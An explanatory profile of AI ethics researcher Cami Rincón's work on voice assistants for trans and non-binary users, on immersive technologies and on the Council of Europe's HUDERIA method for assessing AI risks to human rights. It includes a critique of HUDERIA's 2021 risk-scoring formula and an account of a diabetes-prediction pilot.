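# Cami Rincón on public participation and responsible innovation in AI governance

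## Cami Rincón's career and the ideas behind the work

Cami Rincón is an AI ethics researcher who has worked at the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both in London. Rincón's publications, mostly co-written, are about the people affected by AI systems. They cover whether a product recognises these people, how a government can tell that a system threatens their rights, and how much say they get before a public body uses one.

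Rincón started at Goldsmiths, University of London, with research on gender and voice-activated AI such as Alexa and Siri. This research includes interviews with trans and non-binary people, which Rincón published with Os Keyes and Corinne Cath in 2021, and a prototype voice assistant called Syb. It also led to a course at the Creative Computing Institute of University of the Arts London, according to Rincón's staff biography on the Ada Lovelace Institute's website in April 2025.

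Rincón next worked as a Research Application Officer at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its Public Policy Programme helps governments use both, and public funds paid for all of the programme's research, according to David Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019). Leslie wrote that guide alone, and it became the UK government's official guidance on AI ethics and safety for the public sector. In 2021 the government's National AI Strategy recommended updating and expanding it. Rincón led that work, which was funded by the government's Office for AI and a public research council. It finished in 2023 and produced eight workbooks for civil servants, which Leslie, Rincón and colleagues introduced in *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2023).

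In April 2025, Rincón was a Senior Researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, studying how well responsible-AI and accountability practices work. The institute published a report under Rincón's name that September. It is a research body that began work in 2018 with a mission to make data and AI "work for people and society" (*Strategy 2025–28*, 2025). It is part of the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, and takes grants from other foundations for particular projects.

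### Four terms and a housing list

Four ideas recur in this work, and people often use them interchangeably. An invented example helps to distinguish them. A council has far more applicants for social housing than it has homes, and it plans to buy software that ranks the applicants by need. If the software uses statistical methods, it is an AI system under the definition that Leslie and colleagues adopted. A housing officer would still sign off each letting, but the definition covers systems that assist human judgment as well as systems that replace it.

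**Responsible innovation** means anticipating a technology's effects, and involving the people it affects, while the technology can still be changed. Before signing the contract, the council's staff might ask how the software would rank someone who has spent two years on friends' sofas and has no tenancy record. If it would put this person at the bottom of the list, the council can change the criteria or buy nothing. A review a year after launch could find the same fault, but the homes would already have gone to other people.

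**Stakeholder engagement** is a project team's contact with the people and organisations that its system may affect or that may affect it. Here they include applicants, tenants, housing officers, the software supplier and a local homelessness charity. Even slight contact counts, so a team that writes to every applicant to announce the new software has engaged its stakeholders without giving them any influence over it.

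**Public participation** is a stricter standard because it gives members of the public a part in the decision. Their part may be small, such as answering the council's survey on whether medical need should count for more than time on the waiting list, or large, such as voting on the ranking criteria in a residents' panel. The supplier's meetings with the project team would not count, however frequent, because the supplier does not attend as a member of the public.

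**Deliberation** is participation in which people receive information, discuss it and give reasons before reaching a view. The survey doesn't involve this, but the council would be running a deliberation if it brought thirty residents together over several weekends to question housing officers, the supplier and people on the list, and then asked the residents for recommendations. The Ada Lovelace Institute did something similar in 2020 with its Citizens' Biometrics Council, in which 50 members of the UK public considered which uses of biometrics (technologies that draw on measurements of people's bodies) are acceptable and made 30 recommendations. In 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, reconvened them to advise on its proposed guidance for companies, though the regulator made the decisions. People can deliberate carefully and still have very little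 power.

Rincón's work concerns the public's part in governing AI. Organisations also increasingly use technology to run consultations on any subject, and the two are easy to confuse because both are called participation. In a trial in the London borough of Camden, reported on WiredGov's *Think Tanks* page in early 2026, the think tank Demos took a small group of residents through three online sessions on adult social care, then put the resulting ideas to residents at large. That trial used technology to consult people about social care, whereas Rincón's work is about cases where the AI system is itself the topic. A council could do both at once by using AI to sort residents' comments on its housing software, and it would then be accountable for both systems.

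### Immersive technologies

At the Ada Lovelace Institute, Rincón turned to immersive technologies such as virtual and augmented reality. A grant from the Minderoo Foundation supported the project, "Return to reality", which had three planned publications: an explainer, a discussion paper on how the products have developed and spread, and an assessment of their impacts.

In the explainer *What are immersive technologies?* (2025), Rincon and Perez asked which terms and concepts policymakers and regulators need in order to deal with these technologies. (The institute prints Rincón's name without the accent.) The project team reviewed the literature between November 2023 and May 2024 and interviewed 26 developers, investors, academics and practitioners in the UK, Europe and the US.

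The interviewees did not agree on what makes a technology immersive. Some located it in the user's feeling of being somewhere else, and a few likened that to being lost in a book. Others rejected the comparison, because a book cannot trick the body into sensing something that is not there. Still others looked to technical features such as real-time processing. Company vocabulary adds to the muddle, since Apple talks of "spatial computing", Qualcomm of "extended reality" and Meta of the "metaverse" for much the same group of products. Rincon and Perez settled on four types:

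- Virtual reality puts a single user inside a computer-generated environment, usually through a headset.
- Augmented reality adds digital material to a physical scene that the user can still see directly.
- Mixed reality lets the user handle virtual and physical things at the same time, typically with cameras on the headset relaying the room outside.
- Immersive virtual worlds are shared environments in which people meet as avatars.

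They also avoided calling the physical world the "real" one, after an interviewee warned that this plays down harms such as harassment in virtual spaces.

The most important finding for regulators concerns the data collected by wearable devices, which can record far more than a phone or laptop can. Pokémon Go, an augmented-reality game for phones, collects a player's email address and location but cannot track hands, whereas Meta's Quest 3 headset can. Profiling algorithms use heart rate, pupil dilation and facial expression to infer what Rincon and Perez call a user's "supposed" emotional state, and similar algorithms guess at preferences and gender. Interviewees accepted that a headset needs some of this data to make an avatar move, but they doubted that companies need to collect and store so much of it. Many also complained that companies disclose too little about what they do with it.

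The second publication, *Reality Check* by Rincón and Perez, was published in September 2025 and describes four trends: adoption only in niches, specialised uses across many industries, closer integration with generative AI, and the dominance of large technology companies. Rincón and Perez put Meta's share of the headset market at 70%. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they argue that headsets are heavy, expensive and isolating, make some people nauseous, and have few consumer uses good enough to draw people away from the screens they already have, though the technology is used in factory design, surgery and some therapy. Rincón and Perez also warn that employers may use workers' physiological signals to infer how productive they are, and may base decisions about jobs on scientifically contested inferences. Recent changes to EU and UK privacy law, they say,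 may leave some of this bodily data unprotected.

Jisc's *Ethical use of Extended Reality* (2025) credits the explainer with inspiring an event on the ethics of these technologies for 68 people who work with them in education. All 26 of the explainer's interviewees were experts, and many of them build or sell the products, so the interviews are a good guide to how the industry understands itself but not to what warehouse workers think of wearing smart glasses all day. The project left such questions to its planned impact assessment, which was to include deliberative workshops and examine two cases, immersive social worlds and augmented reality in warehouses.

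Rincón and Perez wrote that the severity and likelihood of a risk depend on a product's design, its purpose, its setting and the people it affects. They cited HUDERIA for this point, a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights that Rincón had helped to develop while at the Alan Turing Institute.

### Whose views are they?

It is unclear which of the ideas in the workbooks came from Rincón. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* has eleven authors, and another workbook in the series, *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023), has thirteen. Both list Leslie first and Rincón second, and their acknowledgements list the writers together without specifying who did what. According to an employer's biography, Rincón led the update, but that role does not establish where the ideas came from. Some of them are older than the update. Leslie was already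 writing about "process-based governance", the scheme around which the workbooks are built, in 2019.

The documents written for the Council of Europe, the 46-country human rights organisation, need even more careful reading. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2022) sets out the larger proposal that included HUDERIA, and Rincón is the last of its six authors. A year earlier, the same Turing team wrote a primer for the Council, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021). The two documents share five authors, but Rincón did not co-author the primer, so it is not evidence of what Rincón thinks. The version of HUDERIA that the Council later adopted is the Council's own text.

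The web page of *What are immersive technologies?* names only Rincon and Perez at the top, but its acknowledgements list four authors, adding Mahi Hardalupas and Hannah Claus. The report came from the Ada Lovelace Institute's team for emerging technology and industry practice. Rincón's post at the institute does not make its other research Rincón's. A different team works on public participation and published, for example, O'Keeffe's *Making good* (2025), a study of what people in different UK communities expect of AI.

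The sensible rule is to credit a claim to everyone who signed the document, and to call a view Rincón's own only where Rincón states it alone or a source names it as Rincón's contribution. Applied to the main publications, it gives this:

| Date | Work | Authors | Whose position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Speaking from Experience*, on voice assistants | Rincón, Keyes and Cath | The three authors' argument, with Rincón as first author |
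| 2022 | *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* | Leslie and colleagues, Rincón sixth of six | A Turing team's proposal to the Council of Europe |
| 2023 | Contribution to *Feminist Designer* (MIT Press) | Rincón, in an edited collection | Rincón's research on gender and AI |
| 2023 | *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* | Leslie and colleagues, Rincón second of eleven | A Turing team's guidance for civil servants |
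| 2023 | *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* | Leslie and colleagues, Rincón second of thirteen | A Turing team's guidance for civil servants |
| March 2025 | *What are immersive technologies?* | Rincon and Perez, with Hardalupas and Claus in the acknowledgements | Research for the Ada Lovelace Institute |
| September 2025 | *Reality Check* | Rincon and Perez | Research for the Ada Lovelace Institute |

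The writing on gender and voice comes closest to an argument of Rincón's own. It continues the research from Goldsmiths, and Rincón is the first author of the 2021 paper, though its claims belong as much to the co-authors, Keyes and Cath.

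## What trans and non-binary people asked of voice assistants

The 2021 paper on voice assistants began as Rincón's master's thesis. Os Keyes, one of the two co-authors, said so in *Os Keyes on Avoiding Universalism and Silver Bullets in Tech Design*, an interview on the podcast The Good Robot, and added that Rincón did most of the work. Evidence of Rincón's own contribution is weaker for most of the later publications.

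Researchers had already written a good deal about gender in voice-activated AI (software that people operate by speaking and that answers in a synthetic voice), much of it about products that sound like women. In *Speaking from Experience*, Rincón, Keyes and Cath (2021) point out that this research had largely overlooked trans people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, and non-binary people, who are not exclusively men or women. They asked trans and non-binary users what they needed, whereas the few earlier studies that considered these users had mostly assumed they needed better representation.

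### Fifteen interviews

They interviewed 15 trans or non-binary users recruited through a call to LGBTQ+ community centres and Facebook groups in two cities, according to VentureBeat's account of the paper. The questions covered how well voice assistants represented the participants, what they would suggest to developers, and what troubled them about the expanding role of these products.

Thirteen of the 15 were negative about how the voices represented them, and 11 said the assistants were not designed for them. Voice is a sensitive subject for many trans people because listeners infer gender from it. Having a voice that doesn't match their gender can be painful, and it can reveal to strangers that they are trans, which may lead to harassment or violence.

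The participants rejected the idea that a voice's pitch determines its gender. They proposed that companies offer a wide range of "ungendered" voices. They said a single voice for trans and non-binary people would ignore the community's diversity and reinforce the belief that certain pitches belong to certain genders.

Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these opinions are, so 13 out of 15 can't be treated as a percentage of trans people. People who belong to an LGBTQ+ centre or group and volunteer to talk about voice assistants may also well have stronger views than those who do neither. But interviews can reveal reasons that a designer had not thought of, and one person with a good reason is enough to show that a design has a problem. The paper's main claim, that developers and researchers had misunderstood what some of their users need, is modest enough for 15 interviews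 to support.

### Representation and recognition

A product represents its users when they can hear someone like themselves in it. Recognition depends on whether its makers treat users as people whose own account of their needs counts. Rincón, Keyes and Cath describe recognition as "a way of affirming the humanity, moral agency and equality of each other". Their participants worried that designers' efforts were superficial, and saw the interest in gender-neutral voices as a sign of this.

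A voice assistant can give non-binary people representation without protecting their privacy. In an invented case, a company releases an assistant with a voice that a non-binary customer likes very much. The assistant still reads out the name on an old billing account when visitors are in the room, and the company keeps recordings from which an employee could work out that the customer is trans. Nobody at the company asked any trans person about either practice.

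Representation still matters. The complaint that 13 participants shared was about the voices, and the paper recommends more representative ones. But it argues that a company can supply a suitable voice without changing how it treats the people who use it. This makes recognition hard to measure. A researcher can play people a voice and ask whether it sounds like them, but judging recognition requires finding out who made the decisions and what happened to the objections.

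### The case of Q

Q was a recorded voice that its makers announced in early 2019 as the first "genderless" voice for technology. The makers included Copenhagen Pride and Virtue, the creative agency of the media company Vice. They hoped to interest Apple, Amazon, Google and Microsoft in it.

Accounts differ on how the team made Q. Screenshot's *IoT has a new voice, and it's genderless* describes a team that recorded more than 20 people (male, female, transgender and non-binary), merged the voices, and adjusted the result to between 145 and 175 hertz, a range that audio researchers consider neutral. More than 4,000 listeners gave feedback. According to Speech Technology's *Q the Genderless Voice Could Be Coming to a Device Near You*, the team recorded dozens of people, but the sound designer, Nis Norgaard, altered just one voice in the end. VentureBeat mentions six recordings. The discrepancy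 matters because a blend of many trans and non-binary speakers would more plausibly represent them than one altered recording.

Rincón, Keyes and Cath wrote that this process "raises as many questions as it answers". In their view, the developers treated trans people as a single population with a single kind of voice, although many trans people are simply men or women. They also objected to treating non-binary voices as a "third gender option". Adding a third category still sorts people, and their participants had complained about sorting people by pitch.

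The critic Sasha Geffen had made a related case in Real Life's *Spoken For*, arguing that pitch is only a small part of what people hear as gender. An assistant that is always polite and obedient fills a role that films and advertising have long given to women, even if its voice is pitched at 160 hertz. Geffen called Q's voice "not a neutral voice, just a neutralized one" because processing had smoothed out the distinctive voices of the trans speakers in its demonstration video.

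Although Q was a weak answer to what the 15 participants wanted, it was a reasonable experiment in reducing stereotypes. Its makers had a second aim, to break the association between women's voices and service, and the voice doesn't need to represent anybody to do that. Some evidence suggests that it could work. *Hearing Ambiguity* (De Cet, Seaborn and colleagues, 2025) summarises two earlier experiments in which people who heard a gender-ambiguous voice were less inclined to assign a gender to a robot. In one of them, this held even when the robot had stereotypically masculine or feminine features. Digital Trends reported that Q's makers also wanted to start a conversation about bias in voice technology, and the 2021 paper is part of that conversation.

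### Privacy, safety and who runs the assistant

Several participants had mixed feelings even about an assistant with trans voices and gender-affirming functions. They worried about privacy and doubted that developers would deliver what they promised. Participants also raised concerns about the safety of having such devices everywhere and about the motives of the very large companies that sell them.

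The privacy worry arises because the more an assistant does for trans users in particular, the more its records reveal about who is trans. Keyes similarly argued in The Good Robot that a campaign for "fair" facial recognition gives companies a reason to collect more surveillance data about the people it was meant to help. Voice technology could create the same incentive, since a company that wants to imitate trans voices needs recordings of trans people.

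At a minimum, the authors say, designers should plan for the privacy risks that trans users face, build functions for trans-specific purposes and offer voices that are representative and gender-affirming. They should do this through participatory design, in which the people who will use a product help to make it. But the authors doubt how much a commercial product can do, so they suggest that researchers and technologists also work outside the companies, on grassroots assistants that trans communities direct and can hold to account. They want these projects to find ways to disrupt voice analytics, the software that infers facts about people from how they speak, where it worsens privacy breaches.

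These two levels are somewhat in tension. If the companies' motives are the problem, trans people who join a company's design workshop may be helping it collect better data about them. A grassroots assistant avoids that, but someone has to pay for it and maintain it, and it will probably reach few people. Keyes would not mind the limited reach. In the podcast, Keyes said that designers probably shouldn't build anything for a billion users, because it will serve most of them badly.

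### Syb

Rincón tried the grassroots approach with Andrew Mallinson of Feminist Internet, a group that makes projects about technology and inequality. They taught a free online course, "Queering Voice AI: Trans Centred Design", which the University of the Arts London (UAL) offered as part of Trans Awareness Week. According to UAL's *Intensive courses*, an open call brought together a team of trans and non-binary people, who produced a prototype voice assistant through participatory design. Feminist Internet says the course lasted one week, lists ten designers besides the two leads, and describes the team only as majority trans and non-binary.

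The prototype, Syb, connects trans and non-binary users to media made by their community. It has a personality and is meant to promote "trans joy". Unlike Q's designers, Syb's started with something that trans people might want to do with an assistant, and the voice was only part of the design.

Rincón calls the method behind this work "trans competent research". In FutureLearn's *Trans competent research*, a video for an online course, Rincón says the researcher Alex Ahmed inspired it. FutureLearn describes it as research tailored to one underserved group so that the results address that group's problems. Rincón and Mallinson also wrote a piece on Syb for Alison Place's collection *Feminist Designer*. Metropolis' *A New Book Explores the Intersection of Design and Feminist Theory* (2023) quotes a line from the piece saying that Syb "aims to generate pluralistic outcomes". This aim is close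 to the interviewees' objection to a single voice for everyone.

There is little sign of what happened to Syb next. It won a fellowship in 2021 that was to pay for development and a launch in 2022, but it is still listed as a prototype on Feminist Internet's projects page, with no usage figures. A small team of trans and non-binary designers made a working prototype in a week, but that doesn't show that people would keep using such an assistant, or that a community could maintain one and hold its makers to account for years.

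### A non-binary voice called Sam

Other researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson from the shortage of voices and set out to make a good non-binary one. Danielescu, Horowit-Hendler and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Inclusive Voices for the 21st Century*, built a text-to-speech voice called Sam with input from non-binary and transgender people. They released the voice, the data and the process for anyone to use. Sam differs from Q in more than pitch. Accenture's *Building non binary voice assistants* (2021), an early presentation of the voice, also mentions speech patterns and intonation, and says the team worked community feedback into the final version.

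In a survey of 1,010 people, non-binary respondents were more likely than others to prefer the non-binary voice, and they rated it higher for trust and intelligence than the masculine and feminine ones. This is the best evidence against reading *Speaking from Experience* as a case for giving up on representation, since many non-binary people seem to want a voice like Sam. The project also followed the 2021 paper's advice about participation, at least in part, but it produced the single fixed voice that the interviewees had warned against.

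In February 2025, De Cet and colleagues played six gender-ambiguous voices, including Sam, to 74 men, 74 women and 74 non-binary people in the UK. Non-binary listeners trusted the voices less and found them less human-like than men and women did, and felt more aversion to them than women did. Across all listeners, Sam came last on every scale, and the favourite was Fable, the only voice with a British accent.

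The two results conflict less than they seem to. Danielescu and colleagues let people compare a non-binary voice with masculine and feminine ones, but all six voices in the 2025 study were gender-ambiguous, so non-binary listeners might have disliked ordinary synthetic voices just as much. The differences between groups were also small. The listener's gender accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust, compared with about 21% for the choice of voice.

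De Cet and colleagues told half the listeners beforehand that the voices were ambiguous, and they write in their discussion that this made non-binary people more critical. But they report the reverse in their results for trust and aversion, where non-binary listeners who had *not* been told gave the harshest ratings. It would be unwise to rely much on this part of the study until someone repeats it.

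### Adjustable voices and what to call them

Some of the later research concerns people with speech disabilities who use speech-generating devices, which speak aloud what the user types or selects. Because the device serves as the user's own voice, the wish for one that fits is bound to be stronger than it is with Alexa. The findings don't transfer directly to voice assistants, but they do test the interviewees' idea that people need a range of voices rather than one more fixed option.

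In *Voices of 'cyborg awesomeness'*, Hope and Székely (2025) played altered voices to 12 non-binary voice assistant users. They asked whether each voice affirmed the listener's gender and whether the listener would like to control that feature of the voice.

| What the researchers changed | Found the voice affirming (of 12) | Wanted the control (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| More breath | at most 1 | 9 |
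| More tension | 7 | 11 |
| Much longer vocal tract | 5 | 12 |
| Much shorter vocal tract | 3 | 12 |
| Two speakers blended, the first dominant | 0 | 12 |
| Two speakers blended, the second dominant | 9 | 12 |
| One speaker turning into another mid-sentence | 6 | 9 |

No voice suited everyone, but in every row of the table most people wanted to be able to adjust the voice. Almost nobody found the breathy voice affirming, yet nine people would have liked to adjust one of its features. Some enjoyed voices that no human could produce. The sample was 12 people from one mailing list, so the exact numbers mean little, but the pattern fits what Rincón's participants said about a single fixed voice.

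Hope, Francis and colleagues (2026) come closest to the 2021 paper's idea of recognition in *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency*. They surveyed three non-binary device users twice, a week apart, and use the term "voice sovereignty" for a person's recognised authority to define and control their own voice. One participant had chosen a voice "based on intelligibility and not identity". Another wrote, "Its my voice and i want the power." Some of the obstacles participants faced were unrelated to sound, such as people who would not wait for them to finish typing. The sample is very small, and the researchers present the study as a first assessment of needs.

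For *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous?* (2026), De Cet, Hope and Torre asked 18 non-binary speakers of American English to label four synthetic voices, without telling them that the voices were modelled on non-binary speakers. Of the 72 labels, 39 included language beyond male and female. The most common were "nonbinary", with nine uses, and "any gender", with seven. The paper recommends those terms, or "queer", for a voice meant to represent people, and "ambiguous" for one meant only to play down gender. That distinction would have helped Q, whose makers wanted to do both. The survey only weakly supports these particular terms, though, since the most common one had just nine uses and 33 of the labels stayed within male and female.

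Mainstream products seem to have changed little. De Cet, Hope and Torre wrote in 2026 that voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa typically sound recognisably masculine or feminine. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), a study of synthetic voices for people who use communication devices, found that commercial libraries still sort voices into male and female. Some of its non-binary respondents had settled for a child's voice as the closest to neutral.

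People who look for ambiguous voices can find them, and two of the six voices in the 2025 listening study came from an online speech generator. Hope and colleagues also list recent systems for making adjustable voices, which can blend speakers, reproduce regional accents or build a voice from a written description. They note that many of the controls rely on gender stereotypes, and that developers still test whether a voice is intelligible, not whether users feel it is their own.

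## How HUDERIA assesses an AI system's risk to human rights

The interviews in *Speaking from Experience* uncovered problems with voice assistants that were already on sale. HUDERIA is a method for finding such problems before a public body buys an AI system, and for judging whether any of them is serious enough to stop the purchase. The Council of Europe adopted it in stages from 2024, building on the Turing team's 2021 proposal.

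### The Council of Europe and its AI treaty

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, and its members include the UK. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join. In *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), the Council of Europe counted 21 signatures, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

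Signatories must ratify the treaty before it can bind them. By late October 2026 only the European Union had done so, on 15 May, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Treaty Database, a Dutch government register. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* explains that the treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The treaty therefore needed four more, including three from member states because the EU is not one. The UK signed on the first day but had not ratified.

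Governments that join the treaty can apply its obligations to private companies or address the risks through other measures. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations, Ukraine that it will take other measures, and the EU that it will rely mainly on its own AI Act.

The treaty requires governments to manage the risks of AI, but it does not require them to use HUDERIA. They may use all of it, part of it or a different method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adds that the guidance has no legal effect and is not an aid to interpreting the treaty.

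### The 2021 proposal

Work on the method began before the treaty existed. In 2021 a Council of Europe committee was drafting possible elements of a legal framework for AI, and its policy group asked the Turing for a practical way to assess AI systems. The group wanted one process that combined human rights assessment, which depends on dialogue with affected people, with the technical checks used in AI development. David Leslie, Christopher Burr, Mhairi Aitken, Michael Katell, Morgan Briggs and Rincón found no clear precedent for such a process, and submitted their own proposal that September.

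They named the whole framework HUDERAF and gave it four parts:

- The preliminary context-based risk analysis is a questionnaire that identifies risks early and tells the team what to do about them.
- The stakeholder engagement process helps the team decide whom to involve, and how.
- The impact assessment, which they called HUDERIA, is a detailed examination of possible harms by the team and affected people, who also plan how to reduce them.
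- The assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the team has met goals such as safety and fairness.

In the version that the Council later adopted, HUDERIA is the name of the whole method.

The questionnaire identifies risk factors, which are features of a system or its surroundings that make harm more likely. One risk factor in the invented example of the council that buys software to rank housing applicants might be that the software learns from past lettings that disadvantaged an ethnic minority. The proposal grades risk factors as prohibitive, major or moderate. A prohibitive factor indicates harm so grave that the team must take preventive action, which can mean not going ahead. A major factor indicates a significant risk that the team may be able to reduce, and a moderate factor indicates a lesser risk.

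Simple if-then rules turn the answers to a questionnaire into a report with a list of tasks and a provisional risk level. The more serious the risk, the more the team should do to manage it and to involve affected people. The questionnaire's template takes up about 130 pages of the proposal, which would be daunting for a small council. Leslie and colleagues thought the whole framework would work best as a single digital platform.

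### Scoring a risk

For each possible harm, the team adds three scores to get a risk index number.

| Gravity of the harm | People affected | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or moderate: 1 | Under 10,000: 0.5 | Unlikely: 1 |
| Serious: 2 | Tens of thousands: 1 | Possible: 2 |
| Critical: 3 | Hundreds of thousands: 1.5 | Likely: 3 |
| Catastrophic: 4 | Over a million: 2 | Very likely: 4 |

A total of 5 or less means low risk, 5.5 or 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

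Suppose a large city's housing software might discriminate against some applicants. The team rates this harm as critical (3) and possible (2). The 50,000 people on the waiting list add 1, so the total is 6, a moderate risk. If the supplier sells the same software to other cities and it ranks 500,000 people, the number of people adds 1.5 instead, and the total is 6.5, a high risk.

The result therefore depends on who does the assessment. If ten cities each assess the software for their own 50,000 applicants, each city will find a moderate risk, while the supplier, counting the applicants in all ten, will find a high one.

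### Problems with the index

The index gives some very different harms the same score:

| Possible harm | Calculation | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely catastrophe, over a million people | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | High |
| Very likely minor harm, over a million people | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | High |
| Likely serious harm, under 10,000 people | 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 | Moderate |

It is hard to defend treating a million confusing letters and a catastrophe alike. A city can apologise and send new letters, but a catastrophe may be irreversible, and the index has no separate score for whether a harm can be reversed.

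HUDERIA's weights don't fit a logarithmic scale, like the one used for earthquakes, which would be one possible defence of adding the scores. On such a scale, adding the scores would amount to multiplying the gravity of a harm by its probability and by the number of people affected, which is a standard way to estimate expected harm. But ten times as many people add only half a point, so a full point would have to stand for a hundredfold increase. "Unlikely" and "very likely" are three points apart, so a very likely harm would have to be a million times as probable as an unlikely one, and few project teams would use the words that way.

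A better argument for giving little weight to the number of people affected is that violating one person's rights is still a violation. A method based mostly on that number would neglect small minorities. But the proposal is inconsistent about small groups. A likely, serious harm to fewer than 10,000 people is "high" risk in its text but scores 5.5, which is moderate, in its table. A team that followed the table would do less about the harm than one that followed the text.

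Leslie and colleagues reply to such worries that the scores are provisional. The team uses them to plan its work and later revisits them with affected people, who may know of harms that the team missed or may consider a harm graver than the team did. This can correct mistaken inputs, but not a faulty formula. The team also uses the first score to help decide how much to involve affected people, so if it wrongly scores a risk as low, it will probably consult fewer of the people who could correct the mistake.

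### The method that the Council adopted

The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the HUDERIA methodology on 28 November 2024. On 5 November 2025 it adopted the COBRA resources, which are lists of risk factors, rights and sectors for use in the first stage. The Council published both texts together in April 2026. According to that publication, the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, approved the COBRA resources in February 2026. The formal decision, also titled *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them. The difference has little practical effect because the guidance is non-binding.

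The adopted method has four elements: COBRA, stakeholder engagement, a risk and impact assessment, and a mitigation plan. It has no assurance case. COBRA has four steps. The team first describes the system, its purpose, its data and the people it may affect. It then looks for risk factors in the setting where the system will operate, in its design and development, and in its deployment. The Council of Europe cautions that these factors tend to accompany harm but do not necessarily cause it.

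Next, the team maps the system's possible effects on particular rights and groups, including benefits, because a system may help some people much more than others. In the last step, triage, the team decides how much more assessment to do. It can stop there if the system is unlikely to affect anyone's rights, and it should abandon the system if it is incompatible with human rights.

The team judges each possible harm by four variables:

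- Scale is how serious the harm would be.
- Scope is how many people it would affect, and for how long.
- Reversibility is how far those people could be restored to their earlier situation.
- Probability is how likely the harm is.

The harm in the housing example is only partly reversible. The council can move a wrongly ranked applicant back up the list, but it can't undo the two years a child has spent living in a single room. The guidance on scope also tells teams to consider what share of a group is exposed, and whether similar systems elsewhere add to the harm, as could happen if ten cities used the same software.

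HUDERIA lets a team choose how to combine the variables. The team may use numbers, a risk matrix or qualitative rules, and it may reorder the elements or use only some of them. For human rights, the guidance recommends considering both grave harms to a few people and lighter harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it emphasises widespread and lasting effects.

Dropping the formula was probably right, because adding scores can rate an unlikely catastrophe the same as a very likely nuisance. But without the formula, mistakes are harder to find. Anyone can redo the addition in the 2021 proposal and see that 5.5 isn't "high", but a critic has much less to check when a team judges a risk to be moderate on balance. Two councils could also follow HUDERIA faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

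### Whether to build the system at all

COBRA also includes "zero questions", which help a team decide whether the benefits of an AI system outweigh its risks. They cover whether AI suits the problem, whether the system will meet the buyer's needs, whether its effects will be fair across groups, whether the data are good enough, whether there are enough people and money to manage the risks, and whether somebody could misuse it.

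The answer to the first of these questions could be reason enough to end the housing software project. Housing officers may already have a points scheme that works about as well and that applicants can understand. If so, making the software more accurate or less biased would be irrelevant. The data might also be a reason to end the project if many applicants, like the one sleeping on friends' sofas, have no tenancy record.

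The organisation that wants the system answers the zero questions itself, which weakens them. A manager who has already promised savings is unlikely to conclude that the old points scheme was good enough.

### Additions in 2026

A new body, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, took over the work in 2026. The Council of Europe reported that the committee adopted two more HUDERIA components at its meeting of 21–23 October, one on stakeholder engagement and one on roles and responsibilities in AI projects. The April publication had left gaps for both, and the committee's mandate required the work by 31 December.

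The Council has also started training people to use the method. In September 2026 it held a "HUDERIA Academy" on health with the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and support from the Turing. Thirty people took part, including policymakers and health professionals. In November, local and regional authorities from 18 European countries attended another in Paris. A 130-page questionnaire would be too much for local authorities. Neither event is evidence that HUDERIA prevents harm.

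### A trial on diabetes prediction

*Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of HUDERIA on XPRS, a tool from Seoul National University that shows which genes contribute most to a person's polygenic risk score. The score adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to estimate the person's inherited risk of a disease, in this case type 2 diabetes. XPRS was still in development and not ready for use in clinics.

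The researchers combined HUDERIA with Z-Inspection, an older method in which experts from several fields discuss realistic scenarios of a system's use. They formed separate groups for medicine, technology, and ethics and law. The seven members of the ethics and law group began with an open discussion of their concerns. They then had ChatGPT draft answers based on the COBRA resources, which the Council had not yet published. Smaller groups corrected the drafts and selected from them, and the full group agreed on the findings.

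The group settled on four areas of concern: physical and mental integrity, privacy, discrimination, and children. Insurers or employers might misuse the scores. The developers had trained the tool on Korean and Japanese data, so its predictions could be less accurate for other people. Families might take a child's score as a certainty. The group also recorded possible benefits, such as better diagnosis in places with few medical resources.

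In the pilot, COBRA's structure helped the group find points that its earlier discussions had missed. But the ChatGPT drafts contained errors and generalities that took substantial work to fix, and reviewing them was awkward because nobody in the group could explain the drafts or felt ownership of them. Beuthan and colleagues concluded that a good assessment needs both a structured list of risks and open discussion among experts.

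The pilot provides useful evidence about ChatGPT's drafts but weaker evidence about COBRA, since it doesn't show how well COBRA works when people answer the questions themselves. The pilot also wasn't independent, because one member of the ethics and law group worked for the Council's AI committee. The working groups consisted of experts, although they recommended involving patient advocates and minority populations.

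The researchers used ChatGPT partly because they were short of time and expertise, even though the paper has 16 authors, several of them specialists in law or ethics. So a council with one overworked data officer will be tempted to take the same shortcut.

### Who checks the assessment?

The HUDERIA methodology has no step for testing whether a language model used in an assessment can reason about human rights. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that could help fill this gap. Models must identify the issue in a realistic situation, recall the relevant law, apply it and propose remedies. So far, all the situations are about the right to water.

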